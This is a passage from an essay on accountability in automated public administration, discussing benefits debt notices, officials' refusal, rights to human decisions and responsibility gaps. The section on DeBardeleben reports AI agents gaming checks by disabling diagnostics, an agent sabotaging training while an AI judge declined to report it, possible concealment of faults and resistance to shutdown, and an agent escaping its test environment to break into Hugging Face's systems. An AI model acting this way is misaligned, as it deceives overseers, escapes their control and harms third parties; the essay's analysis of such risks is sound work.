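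The Dutch fines agency came close to creating a sink on purpose. Its managers initially thought that drivers should not be able to contact it, so the penalty notices gave no telephone number. The history of student grants is more encouraging. Management lost sight of the students after the 1986 law, but complaints became so numerous that they helped bring about the 1996 reorganisation. The complaints reached management without caseworkers to pass them on, although it took about ten years.

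In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum draw on the philosopher John Dewey to argue that people learn both while forming a judgement about an unclear situation and when they later reflect on the results. They adopt Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between judgement and reckoning, and add that people can use calculation when they judge, but calculation alone involves no judgement. They fear that organisations will come to treat the two as the same and stop asking whether their goals still make sense. If the benefits agency measures success by the money it recovers, its program could get better at recovering money while nobody asks whether back pay should count as an overpayment.

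They assume a link between judgement and learning but do not test it. The link is convincing for goals, which people have to choose, but less so for ordinary mistakes, because what officials learn stays with them unless the agency has some way of collecting it. If the agency recorded why tribunals cancelled its notices, one analyst with a spreadsheet might find the back-pay problem sooner than a hundred clerks who had each seen two such cases and told nobody.

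### Refusing an order

Schmitz and Bryson connect refusal with stewardship, the public service's task of keeping the state stable and able to serve the public over the long term. When officials differ in moral outlook, some are likely to question or expose a bad instruction, and a government will find it harder to impose an extreme policy quickly. In *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, a set of extracts from *Economy and Society*, Weber writes that bureaucracies have regular disciplinary procedures and protect officials from a superior's arbitrary power. He did not have refusal in mind, but an official whose superior cannot sack him on a whim takes a smaller risk when he says no.

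The philosopher Hannah Arendt is the best-known source for the idea that officials do terrible things because they fail to think. In 1961 she attended the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she called him thoughtless, by which she did not mean stupid. He spoke in clichés, cared about his career and seemed unable to see anything from another person's standpoint. He could exercise careful judgement about trains and timetables, but on her account he lacked moral reflection.

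Historians have challenged this portrait. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), Bettina Stangneth drew on Eichmann's writings and recorded conversations in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he told Nazi sympathisers that he regretted not having killed more Jews. She concluded that the dull functionary in the courtroom was a role he had played to save himself. The historian Christopher Browning thinks Arendt's idea fits many perpetrators but not Eichmann. Some of her defenders, including Roger Berkowitz, answer that a fanatic can also be thoughtless in her sense, because he has closed his mind to the standpoint of anyone outside the movement.

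The dispute matters because more reflection on his orders would not have stopped a convinced antisemite. Refusal would have had to come from the people around him, and the historical record is discouraging about whether people who are able to refuse will do so. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a German reserve police battalion that was ordered in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów. The commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward at once, although others later found ways to avoid shooting.

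Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that relies less on individual conscience. They hold that states serve people's interests partly because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and workers. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security forces, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow him. Rulers know this, so the threat may restrain them even when nobody carries it out. If this argument is right, a state will become less responsive to people as it needs fewer of them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can be more independent of their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. They expect AI to appeal to governments partly because an AI that governments can control will not challenge authority out of personal conviction.

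This is a forecast about whole societies, and the oil states are only an analogy for it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that technological progress will be uninterrupted. The reasoning behind the forecast also supports the need for officials more directly than the need for reflection. An official who strikes over her own pension puts as much pressure on the state as one who objects to how it treats claimants. If dependence on people keeps a state responsive, it matters that the state needs its officials, and their reflection matters mainly because it affects what they use their power to demand.

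### The moral agency framework

Schmitz and Bryson would let a government agency use AI on three conditions: clear and just lines of accountability must lead to human beings, the people who work with a system must be able to verify that it functions correctly, and the system must not damage stewardship or the faithful implementation of the law.

Schmitz and Bryson's argument for human accountability rests on penalties. Officials care about their jobs, their standing and their freedom, so the prospect of losing them affects how they behave. An engineer can design a program to respond to incentives, but can just as easily remove the response or wipe the program's memory, so deleting the program does not punish it. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they have mistaken a machine for a moral agent, an idea close to Nissenbaum's computer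 as scapegoat. They think ethics sinks are avoidable because they result from how people design systems and institutions. The person held accountable must also have had room to act, since otherwise he is only a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure he had little control over.

The condition about verification is harder to meet than it sounds. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials do not need to understand a system's inner workings, because they can compare its inputs with its outputs. Their example is a program that highlights the disputed points in two documents, and a reader can easily check the highlights. To check the care worker's notice, however, someone would have to open her file, and the agency bought the program to avoid that work.

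Checking a sample costs less than checking every file, but the agency learns less from it. Suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 notices are wrong and staff check 500 at random. They will find about ten errors, and about 990 people will still have an undetected wrong notice. If the ten errors have a common cause, such as back pay, staff can search for the rest. They are then exercising judgement about the system, which helps the 990 more than a quick look at each file would have.

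The framework also contains a tension, because officials who can slow down a cruel policy can also slow down a lawful policy that voters want. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge this trade-off, but think most agencies are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in the other. That may be true of record-keeping, but it does not help much when an official refuses to carry out a minister's order and each claims to be defending democracy.

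### Discretion and unequal treatment

The Dutch grant officials had plenty of discretion and did not always use it well. They gave a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis observe that an expert system would not take into account how an applicant had travelled.

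The stakes are much higher in asylum cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared the decisions of American immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain this gap, because they shared a nationality and a court, and courts generally assigned cases without looking at their merits. Nationwide, female judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%.

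These figures are especially awkward for Zacka's argument, because the variety of moral dispositions he values in an institution also means that people with similar claims can get opposite results. A strict judge and a lenient one may balance each other in the court's annual statistics, but each applicant appears before only one of them.

Automation can also be arbitrary. Bovens and Zouridis point out that a rigid system treats people alike even when their circumstances differ, so a driver who missed the speed limit because the sign was gone would be treated like any other speeding driver. But a uniform mistake is easier to correct. Once a court had rejected the travel expenses rule, the agency could fix the program for every student, whereas no single ruling could have made the Miami judges consistent. Agencies can also reduce such differences without automation by issuing guidance, publishing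 each judge's grant rate or having a second judge review unusual decisions. The asylum figures are strong evidence against leaving officials unsupervised, but they do not show that an institution would be better off without officials who exercise judgement.

### What could survive with few officials

A small staff could still deal with many unforeseen cases. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let officials consider circumstances that the system ignores, and a guarantee that a member of staff will assess anyone's situation on request. These measures would be enough for the care worker if she wrote in. A claimant who assumed that the computer must be right would not write in, so the agency would also need a way to find unusual cases, perhaps with a language model, and pass them to a person with the power to depart from the rule.

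An agency also needs few people to carry complaints upward, provided it has a telephone number, staff who can change a decision, and a way for those staff to reach the designers. Bovens and Zouridis also suggest customer panels to help refine the system. Learning might even be easier in an agency with few officials, since a handful of designers can correct a rule for everyone at once. But they would have to look for the rule's effects deliberately, because they would no longer meet the people it affects.

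Whether officials' refusal can check a policy depends heavily on how many people the policy needs. Suppose one official in twenty would refuse to carry out a cruel policy. In an agency with 1,000 caseworkers, about 50 would refuse, and their colleagues, the courts and the press would probably hear of it. Now suppose ten engineers could put the same policy into effect by changing a program. If each was as likely as a caseworker to refuse, there would be about a 60% chance that none would. A single engineer who refused might hold up the whole policy rather than a small part of it, but a minister who needs only ten people can select ones who are likely to comply.

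## The case that accountability can do without a human judgement in each decision

An institution may be accountable without a human judging each case. An agency run by ten engineers, for example, may be a poor check on a cruel minister and still be accountable for every notice it sends. This view has two versions. In the system-level version, people think carefully about rules, error rates, audits and remedies, and leave individual cases to a program. The more radical structural version treats accountability as an arrangement that produces explanations, corrections and consequences, and holds that the arrangement does not need human reflection as such.

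### Reasons for a right to a human decision

European data protection law seems to grant people a right to have a person decide their case. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq asks what could justify such a right. He considers decisions that states make in large numbers and with enough past data to make predictions, such as those about welfare, bail and the risk an offender poses. This excludes many of the questions that courts settle at trial.

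People choose a program's goal, its training data and the facts it considers, so every automated decision already involves some human judgement. Huq concludes that a right to a human decision would add nothing unless it required a person to step in after the program had classified someone. If the right exists, it entitles the care worker to have an official look again at the £640. Huq considers four kinds of reason for such a right and finds none of them sufficient: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the way a state ought to act, and the wider effects of automation.

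Huq observes that American law entitles people to a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level, not to a correct result in every case. Where a program and a person can do the same task, the program often makes fewer errors. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases in which about 20% of the defendants whom courts released reoffended. The researchers estimated that following a program's forecasts would have halved that rate. Errors may still fall more heavily on one racial group, and a program generally cannot equalise every measure of error between groups at once. But human judges face the same problem and often make more errors overall.

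Comparisons like this need an outcome that somebody can check later, such as a new offence. Whether back pay ought to count as income in the month it arrives is a normative question, and no later event will show the answer. Huq accepts that programs are unsuited to such questions, so his argument from accuracy covers only the factual part of a decision like the care worker's.

Huq doubts that the law protects people's interest in taking part in a decision when it makes no difference to the result. The American right to a lawyer, for instance, is mostly a right to choose who will speak for you. He also denies that a human decision-maker necessarily shows people more respect than a machine does. A welfare claimant might find a program less humiliating than a hearing, where she must let a powerful stranger examine her failings and the stranger may take a dislike to her. Software can sometimes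 explain another program's output better than an official could. Nor does she have a right to mercy, since officials are free to withhold it.

That last reply is inadequate because the burglar can concede that he has no right to a lighter sentence and still claim that somebody with the power to grant one should hear his plea.

### When the person knows something the program does not

The most persuasive reason for a human decision is that the person affected may have information the program lacks. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

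Huq objects that people with weak claims would ask for a review as well as people like Taylor, that those with money or education would probably ask more often, and that reviewers would make mistakes of their own. Suppose 1,000 of the benefits agency's 50,000 notices are wrong. Of the people who received those, 400 appeal, and so do 3,000 people whose notices were right. If officials decide 90% of appeals correctly, they cancel 360 wrong notices and 300 right ones, and the number of errors falls only from 1,000 to 940. If they decide 80% correctly, the number rises to 1,280.

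This is a serious objection, but it depends on counting all errors equally. Wrongly taking £640 from a part-time care worker does more harm than wrongly letting someone keep it. If it does three times as much harm, reviews are worth having even when officials get only 80% of them right. Huq is right that wrong cancellations do harm too, since the money could have gone to someone in need, but the balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how well people review. He thinks they usually review badly, and his main example is American federal sentencing. After the Supreme Court stopped treating the sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005, differences between judges increased sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too. He acknowledges that a disparity alone does not prove that anyone received the wrong sentence.

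He adds that new information often cannot matter, because the law fixes in advance which facts count. If the speed limit is 50 miles an hour, a driver who exceeds it gains nothing by explaining that she was driving carefully. But the agency can still have the relevant facts wrong. Taylor's record was wrong, and she needed somebody to notice the error, not to grant her an exception to the rule.

Huq's last reply is that if a program ignores something important, the agency should improve the program for everyone instead of correcting it one person at a time. He allows that individual reviews might help diagnose faults, along with audits. Individual reviews may be more useful than that suggests, because a claimant with a letter from her employer can point straight to a fault that an auditor would have to know to look for.

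### How the state acts, and what follows from it

Other arguments for human judgement concern how the state behaves, whatever the result. One is that officials should have reasons for what they do. Huq replies that officials often give none, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the program's goal and data. Because those reasons are in the code, officials may find it harder to change them afterwards to suit a particular case.

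This directly answers the worry that an agency can only put its reasons together after an appeal arrives. If the designers decided to count wages in the month of payment because it was simpler and usually harmless, the agency can give the tribunal that reason, which really was the basis of the decision. It can't give such a reason if the designers never thought about back pay.

A related complaint is that programs judge people by statistics about others. Huq explains what is right about this with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. In it, a man's laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. While he is out, he believes the screen is blue, and so does a friend who walks past and sees it. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been another colour. Similarly, if a court punished people because most people like them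 were guilty, the punishment would not depend on what each person had done, and it would not deter anyone.

Huq thinks this matters when the state assigns blame for a past act, but not when it predicts a future one, which is how states mostly use machine learning. He also says that the interest in deterrence belongs to the state and not to the person affected. That seems wrong when someone is punished on the basis of an average, because they have a complaint whether or not the punishment deters others. But this is not a reason to require a human decision. An automated decision can use facts about the individual, as the care worker's notice used her own tax record, and a human official can rely on stereotypes.

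The remaining reasons concern wider effects. Automation makes it easier for a state to use its powers. It can also encourage excessive trust in machines, give more power to already powerful organisations, and slow the development of the law. Huq takes these dangers seriously, and even suggests that keeping people involved in drone strikes might be worthwhile because it would limit the number of strikes. But he thinks an individual right is a poor remedy, because it relies on scattered and often vulnerable people choosing to use it. He would prefer frequent audits, or measures that break up concentrations of power.

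### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq rules out using programs where there is too little data or where a decision has an ethical component, because he thinks machines will be unable to make such decisions for the foreseeable future. This limit depends on what machines can do, so it could change. It is less secure now than it was in 2020, because researchers have since found moral reasoning in language models.

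Within these limits, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he says that defining what this requires will take more work. Under such a right, a court would ask whether a flawed system had classified Catherine Taylor, not simply whether it had classified her wrongly. He compares this to criminal trials, where requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt means accepting that juries will convict some innocent people.

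The comparison does not support leaving a known mistake alone. A legal system can accept in advance that 1 conviction in 100 will be wrong, but it cannot keep someone in prison after learning that he was wrongly convicted. Similarly, a low error rate may justify sending debt notices that nobody has read, but it does not justify refusing to correct a notice that the recipient can prove is wrong.

An auditor who examines the agency's error rates is a forum in Bovens's sense, provided that he can question the agency and it can face consequences. The agency would then be accountable to the auditor for the system, but not to the care worker unless she also had someone to ask about her £640. The system-level version is therefore more convincing if it includes a remedy for individuals, even though Huq regards individual review by a person as a poor use of scarce resources.

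### From a better decision to a duty to automate

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's analysis and proposes that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. His test for an automated system is whether it improves decisions. Governments would have to design such systems thoughtfully, test them before use and audit them repeatedly.

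The proposal makes it harder to defend bad human decisions by pointing to the faults of machines. Some claimants now wait years for an official to decide their case, and Coglianese thinks many of them might prefer a machine. He expects that some people may eventually demand a right to have a machine decide. He mentions eBay's automated system for resolving disputes, whose users are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This is suggestive but weak evidence about government, because people who pursue a dispute may already have been keener customers, and they can take their business elsewhere, while benefits claimants cannot.

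Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that where AI outperforms people, people should have a right to demand it, institutions should have a duty to use it, and the law should sometimes forbid human intervention. She observes that many laws and bills restrict AI while almost none require it, and attributes this partly to people's preference for the status quo and their tendency to overrate their own abilities. One of her precedents comes from aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

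Lobel would decide whether a machine is better than people by comparing the two on six points: how well they perform now, how many people they can serve, how well their decisions can be explained, how easily their failures can be traced, how much they are likely to improve, and who is liable when they go wrong.

One of her examples is close to the care worker's situation. Many Americans with criminal records are entitled to have them cleared but have to apply. The legal scholar Colleen Chien has argued that the state should take over that burden by automating the process. People who plainly qualify and are held back only by paperwork seem to gain little from having an official consider each file. Finding everyone who is owed a benefit could be as valuable a use of automation as finding everyone who owes a debt.

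It is hard to say whether a program "outperforms" officials if it is more accurate but its failures are harder to trace, because Lobel's six points do not include a way to trade one against another. Deciding how much each point matters is a moral judgement about the system. A duty to automate would therefore still need people who reflect, and who can withdraw the program if the comparison changes. Combining that duty with a ban on human intervention in decisions like the debt notice would be dangerous, because the tribunal's power to cancel the notice is part of what makes the agency accountable.

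Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also rejects a general right to a human decision. He examines the purposes people have given for it, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has served none of them. But he still wants the law to protect human agency, by which he means more than having a human in the loop, and to give people ways to shape and contest automated decisions. He argues that people should be involved before, after and above the loop.

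For the benefits agency, this might mean consulting claimants before it adopts the back-pay rule, giving the care worker an effective way to challenge her notice, and having a regulator supervise the whole system. These examples illustrate how Adams-Prassl's approach could avoid the weakness in Huq's, because a person who receives a wrong notice can challenge it without anyone having to read every notice.

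### Programs that give and demand accounts

The computer scientists Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what it would take for programs both to give an account and to receive one, roles that everyone discussed so far has assumed people would fill. They describe much the same process of explanation, questioning and judgement as Bovens. Besides a sanction, they say, a judgement can lead to putting the mistake right, paying compensation, or changing the system to prevent a repeat.

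They illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to another robot that is rescuing casualties, and takes a longer route. An obstacle missing from its map then delays it for hours, and the wounded get worse. A human operator asks the robot why it didn't take the direct route, and it answers that the rescue robot was in the way. The operator then asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It answers that its rules allow a request only when the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

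The operator reduces the limit to one hour, sends a drone with the supplies, and orders more frequent mapping. To make time for this, she postpones the mapping drones' maintenance. A few days later, several of them stop working. Her own supervisor investigates, finds that she did not consult a technician, and introduces a rule requiring operators to do so.

None of the robots reflects on whether its rules are right, but the operator gets real explanations and can act on them. The robot's answer about the map is also better than many human answers, because it states the rule that actually determined what the robot did. To answer, a program must keep a record of the information it had at each decision, the options it considered and why it chose one. Cranefield and Oren leave open how much the program should record and, since few people could read the whole record, how it should select what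 to tell the person asking.

The same robot could answer to a program instead of the operator. Cranefield and Oren want agents that can do what the operator does, including decide when to start an inquiry, judge the answers and choose remedies. This is the closest the debate comes to a working picture of the structural version. Suppose a supervising program asked the benefits system why it had sent the care worker's notice, found that the system had ignored the dates, refunded the £640, changed the rule and traced everyone else the rule had affected. The care worker would get more from this than from a tired official who confirmed the debt, and it is not obvious what accountability would still lack.

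One possible answer is that somebody has to decide that the old rule was a mistake. The robot obeyed its rule about maps perfectly, but the operator concluded that the rule was wrong for an earthquake and that the lives at stake justified extra surveys. A supervising program would need a standard for reaching that conclusion, and a person would have had to choose the standard or let another program choose it. Cranefield and Oren suggest that language models might advise on such judgements, but they present this as a subject for research, and their own example keeps a human operator who answers to a supervisor. Their work makes the structural version easier to imagine but does not give a case in which it has succeeded.

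### Cases that nobody foresaw

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that a human must always make some public decisions, which they call the "non-delegable core". These include decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement about circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance. Even if a machine decided perfectly, they say, nobody present in the act of deciding could answer for it. Weizenbaum, by contrast, bases his argument on what machines lack.

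A defender of the system-level version will say that people wrote the framework, so the decisions made within it are theirs. Engin and colleagues reply that this fails when the program applies a rule to circumstances its writers did not anticipate. The people who wrote the benefits agency's income rule decided how to treat ordinary wages and may never have thought about back pay, but the program applied the rule to back pay too. On this account, the care worker's debt was not their decision, even though they wrote the rule.

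The people who wrote the rules knew that unusual cases would occur and chose to let the program handle them, so they can answer for taking that risk even though they did not foresee this result. Parliaments also pass laws that cover cases they did not foresee, but an official or a judge can then ask whether the law should apply. The comparison therefore supports automation only if someone can ask the same question about the notice before it does lasting harm. Sending unusual cases to officials would help, but the program has to detect them first, and a payment of £1,900 in March looks like any other wages.

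The objection about unforeseen circumstances also supports less than Engin and colleagues conclude from it. A parking fine is an exercise of coercive power, but the council can specify nearly everything about it in advance, so the objection gives no reason to have a person present when the program issues an ordinary fine. It does apply to a driver whose passenger collapsed, but she can explain this afterwards.

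Engin and colleagues describe a traditional system of government in which a minister bore personal responsibility for every decision made under his authority and parliament could remove him. But the minister was not present when most of those decisions were made. If he could be accountable for a clerk's decision that he had never heard of, they would need more argument to show that he can't be accountable for a program's. They could reply that the clerk had at least considered the case. That would be a reason to value the clerk's judgement, but the minister still answered to parliament.

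Their argument against relying on a second program for oversight is stronger. When one AI system reviews another, they say, the chain of authority gets longer without reaching a person. This is a problem for the structural version. If the supervising program refunds the £640 but nobody can be questioned about how it supervises, the care worker gets her money back but no account from anyone with authority over her. It is less of a problem for the system-level version, which allows ten programs in a row as long as an identifiable person answers for them at the end.

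Engin and colleagues concede that well-designed programs can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They also accept that judging each case individually is not always the remedy. A platform that removes posts may make millions of decisions that are individually minor but together change what the public can discuss, and no one looking at a single post would notice the change. Engin and colleagues want somebody to monitor the whole pattern continuously and have the power to correct it, which is what the system-level version recommends.

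### Sanctions and systems with nothing to lose

Accountability can also fail before anyone asks for an explanation. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) notes that people usually know that misusing their authority could damage their future, and this affects how they act before anything has gone wrong. An AI system has no career, reputation or liberty to lose, so the prospect of sanctions cannot restrain it in the same way. Schmitz and Bryson make a similar point about punishing programs, but DeBardeleben is mainly concerned with what influences a decision while it is being made.

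He describes an AI agent assigned to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off a diagnostic, but this could hide evidence that the physics is wrong. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but she would know that a colleague could find out. Engineers can retrain the agent or shut it down afterwards, but that gives it no reason to resist the shortcut now unless it has some stake in the future. Predicting the consequences is not enough either, because an agent could foresee that it would hide a problem and do it anyway if its designers had rewarded finishing the simulation.

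DeBardeleben partly accepts the reply that the institution can be punished, since nobody expects an autopilot to be accountable and liability gives organisations a reason to be careful. But a fine after the event does not itself stop the agent from taking the shortcut, so the organisation has to turn its fear of liability into controls that work in time, such as narrow permissions, reliable logs and approval for risky changes.

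Designers could instead try to build systems that care about sanctions. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks it is accountable for, to avoid penalties. That holds only if its designers have made penalties matter to it. DeBardeleben accepts that designers may be able to do this, but warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own future might conceal its faults or resist being shut down. Likewise, an official who fears for her job may be more careful, or may hide the complaint that would expose her mistake.

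How much the asymmetry matters depends on the kind of system. The program that sent the care worker's notice follows fixed instructions, so the people who need help resisting temptation are those who wrote its rules. An AI agent told to recover as much money as possible, with some freedom to choose how, would be more worrying. It might stop asking employers which period a payment covered, because the answers tended to reduce the debt.

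DeBardeleben's solution is that no component should be the only one to approve and audit the actions it proposes. One component might suggest a change, another examine the evidence, and a third block sensitive actions until a person or an independent system agrees. Having one copy of a model check another would add little. He cites simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report it. Automated review can fail for the same reason, even when the reviewer looks independent on an organisation chart.

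DeBardeleben's most striking example is a real incident from July 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No person had directed each step, but DeBardeleben traces the episode to human choices. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on barriers that failed. The incident is a strong argument against trusting such agents with little supervision. It is also evidence that investigators can question an organisation about thousands of actions that nobody considered at the time, if someone has kept the records.

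### Whether people accept machine decisions

A system could satisfy auditors and still fail because the public will not accept it. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city abandoned the program, went back to human decisions, and found defective pipes far less often. Acceptance may also affect obedience. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have linked being heard by an official to greater compliance with the law, although other researchers have questioned the evidence.

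In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments on whether people would regard an AI judge as fair. The results came out just before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had much experience of talking to AI systems. Participants generally thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer, a difference the researchers called the "human-AI fairness gap". But in some circumstances, people considered a robot court no less fair than a human one. The researchers concluded that the public may not think human judges have an advantage in fairness that nothing else could match.

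The same three researchers and two new collaborators studied the question again in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, a total of 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Participants again saw the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer examined the recommendation only minimally.

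Chen and colleagues found that a reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among others. An institution that relied on the overall result could overlook the people a nominal reviewer does not reassure. The participants were also evaluating decisions for a study, and someone facing prison might care more about how long the judge spent on the file.

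Minimal scrutiny was enough for participants to see a decision as fair, which suggests that they did not require someone to have really considered it. This gives some support to Huq's suspicion that the demand for human review may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and one that the next generation may not share. But participants may have valued the fact that a person had the authority to say no, whether or not she used it, or may have assumed that she would use it when it mattered. In the second case, their approval would depend on a belief that could be false. An agency could get much of the same gain in perceived fairness by paying someone to approve its decisions at a glance, even though those decisions would still be solely automated.

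## Can anyone be blamed for a decision that nobody considered?

A claimant can be angry with an official who approves a debt notice at a glance, but the official may deserve little of the blame. If no official reviews the notice, it is even less clear who deserves it. The agency can be accountable for the notice even if no one is at fault, but blame still matters because people who expect to escape it have less reason to take care.

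### Control and awareness

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. She must have had control over what happened, and she must have been aware of what she was doing and what might result. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has control of the syringe but doesn't know what is in it.

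Automation seems to remove both conditions. No official could have stopped the care worker's notice, and none knew about her back pay. The designers controlled the rule about income, but perhaps none of them thought about wages that arrive late.

Whether people can be blamed for a decision they never considered depends on when ignorance is an excuse. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argued in the early 2000s that ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for it, and that they are to blame for it only if they earlier did something they knew was wrong, such as ignoring a warning. On this view, blame would rarely be justified, because careless people seldom realise they are being careless. George Sher disagreed in *Who Knew?* (2009). In one of his examples, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a problem there, and forgets about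 the dog. She never chose to risk its life, but most people would blame her. Sher thinks people can be responsible for failing to notice something they had good evidence of, if the failure stems from their own character and habits of mind.

Rosen thinks a designer who never thought about back pay is blameless unless she earlier knowingly skipped work she should have done. Sher thinks it matters whether the evidence she had should have made her think of it. Employers pay part-time staff late often enough that it probably should have. If Sher is right, somebody may be to blame for failing to consider the problem.

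### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can be blamed for some of the harms caused by machines that learn. Traditionally, the operator is responsible if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operator has control because the manual describes what the machine will do, but a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory no longer fits any such description.

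One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns by trial and error how people move around the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's staff did nothing to cause it. A mathematical proof that waiting times will eventually become short would not have helped anyone foresee the delay. Matthias thinks such errors are unavoidable because the system has to try things out to learn. He also thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

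In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they no longer control what it has learned to do, much as parents don't control their grown-up children. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Yet Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone to take responsibility for each death, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy. An army that used such weapons would therefore wrong either the people the weapons killed or the officer it punished.

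Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but not mature enough to bear responsibility themselves. One reply is that people do blame commanders for sending children into battle, whatever a particular child goes on to do. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery takes responsibility for shells that land off target. He denies that the same is true of a weapon that really chooses, but an officer who knows that his weapon may choose badly seems to have at least as much reason as the artillery officer to hold back.

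Matthias's argument does not cover the care worker's notice, because the program that sent it follows fixed rules. He says the programmer is always responsible for errors in a traditional program. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large organisations produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to what these organisations do. They distinguish four gaps, and each could occur at the benefits agency.

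| Gap | What is missing | Example from the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | Designers, supplier and managers each made a small contribution, and none could foresee the result |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A caseworker can't tell the claimant why her screen shows a debt of £640 |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to a forum | The supplier refuses to tell the tribunal how the program works |
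| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | Engineers think their job is to match records quickly, and leave fairness to the agency |

A remedy for one gap may not close another. If engineers made the program fully explainable, the tribunal might learn exactly how it reached £640, but that would not mean anyone could have foreseen the mistake. Public accountability can also fail for reasons that have little to do with technology. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American states where private contractors could not or would not explain the errors their systems made in allocating welfare benefits.

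### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may be unable to control the car at that moment. People blame him anyway, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this *tracing*: a person who lacks control or awareness when the harm happens may still be to blame for it because of an earlier choice they made with both control and awareness.

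Suppose the supplier of the debt program recommends a trial on 2,000 old cases. The manager cancels the trial to meet a deadline, although she knows it is meant to find people the program would bill wrongly. The agency then sends 50,000 notices, of which 1,000 are wrong because the program mishandles back pay. If the old cases were typical, the trial would have found about 40 such errors.

The manager is on holiday when the notice goes out and has never heard of the care worker, so she has no control over the notice and no awareness of it. But she had both when she cancelled the trial, because she could have let it go ahead and knew that without it any errors would reach real people. She didn't need to foresee this claimant, or even back pay, any more than the drunk driver needed to foresee which cyclist he would hit. Blame for the £640 demand therefore traces to her, even though nobody considered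 the demand.

Small changes to the story would change who is to blame and for what. If the error arose because the tax authority changed its record format a month after the launch, the trial could not have caught it. The manager would still be to blame for skipping the trial, but not for this notice. If a minister had threatened to dismiss her unless she launched on time, much of the blame would shift to him. If she had held the trial, found the 40 errors and launched anyway, she would have knowingly accepted them, and a forum would have to ask whether anything justified that decision.

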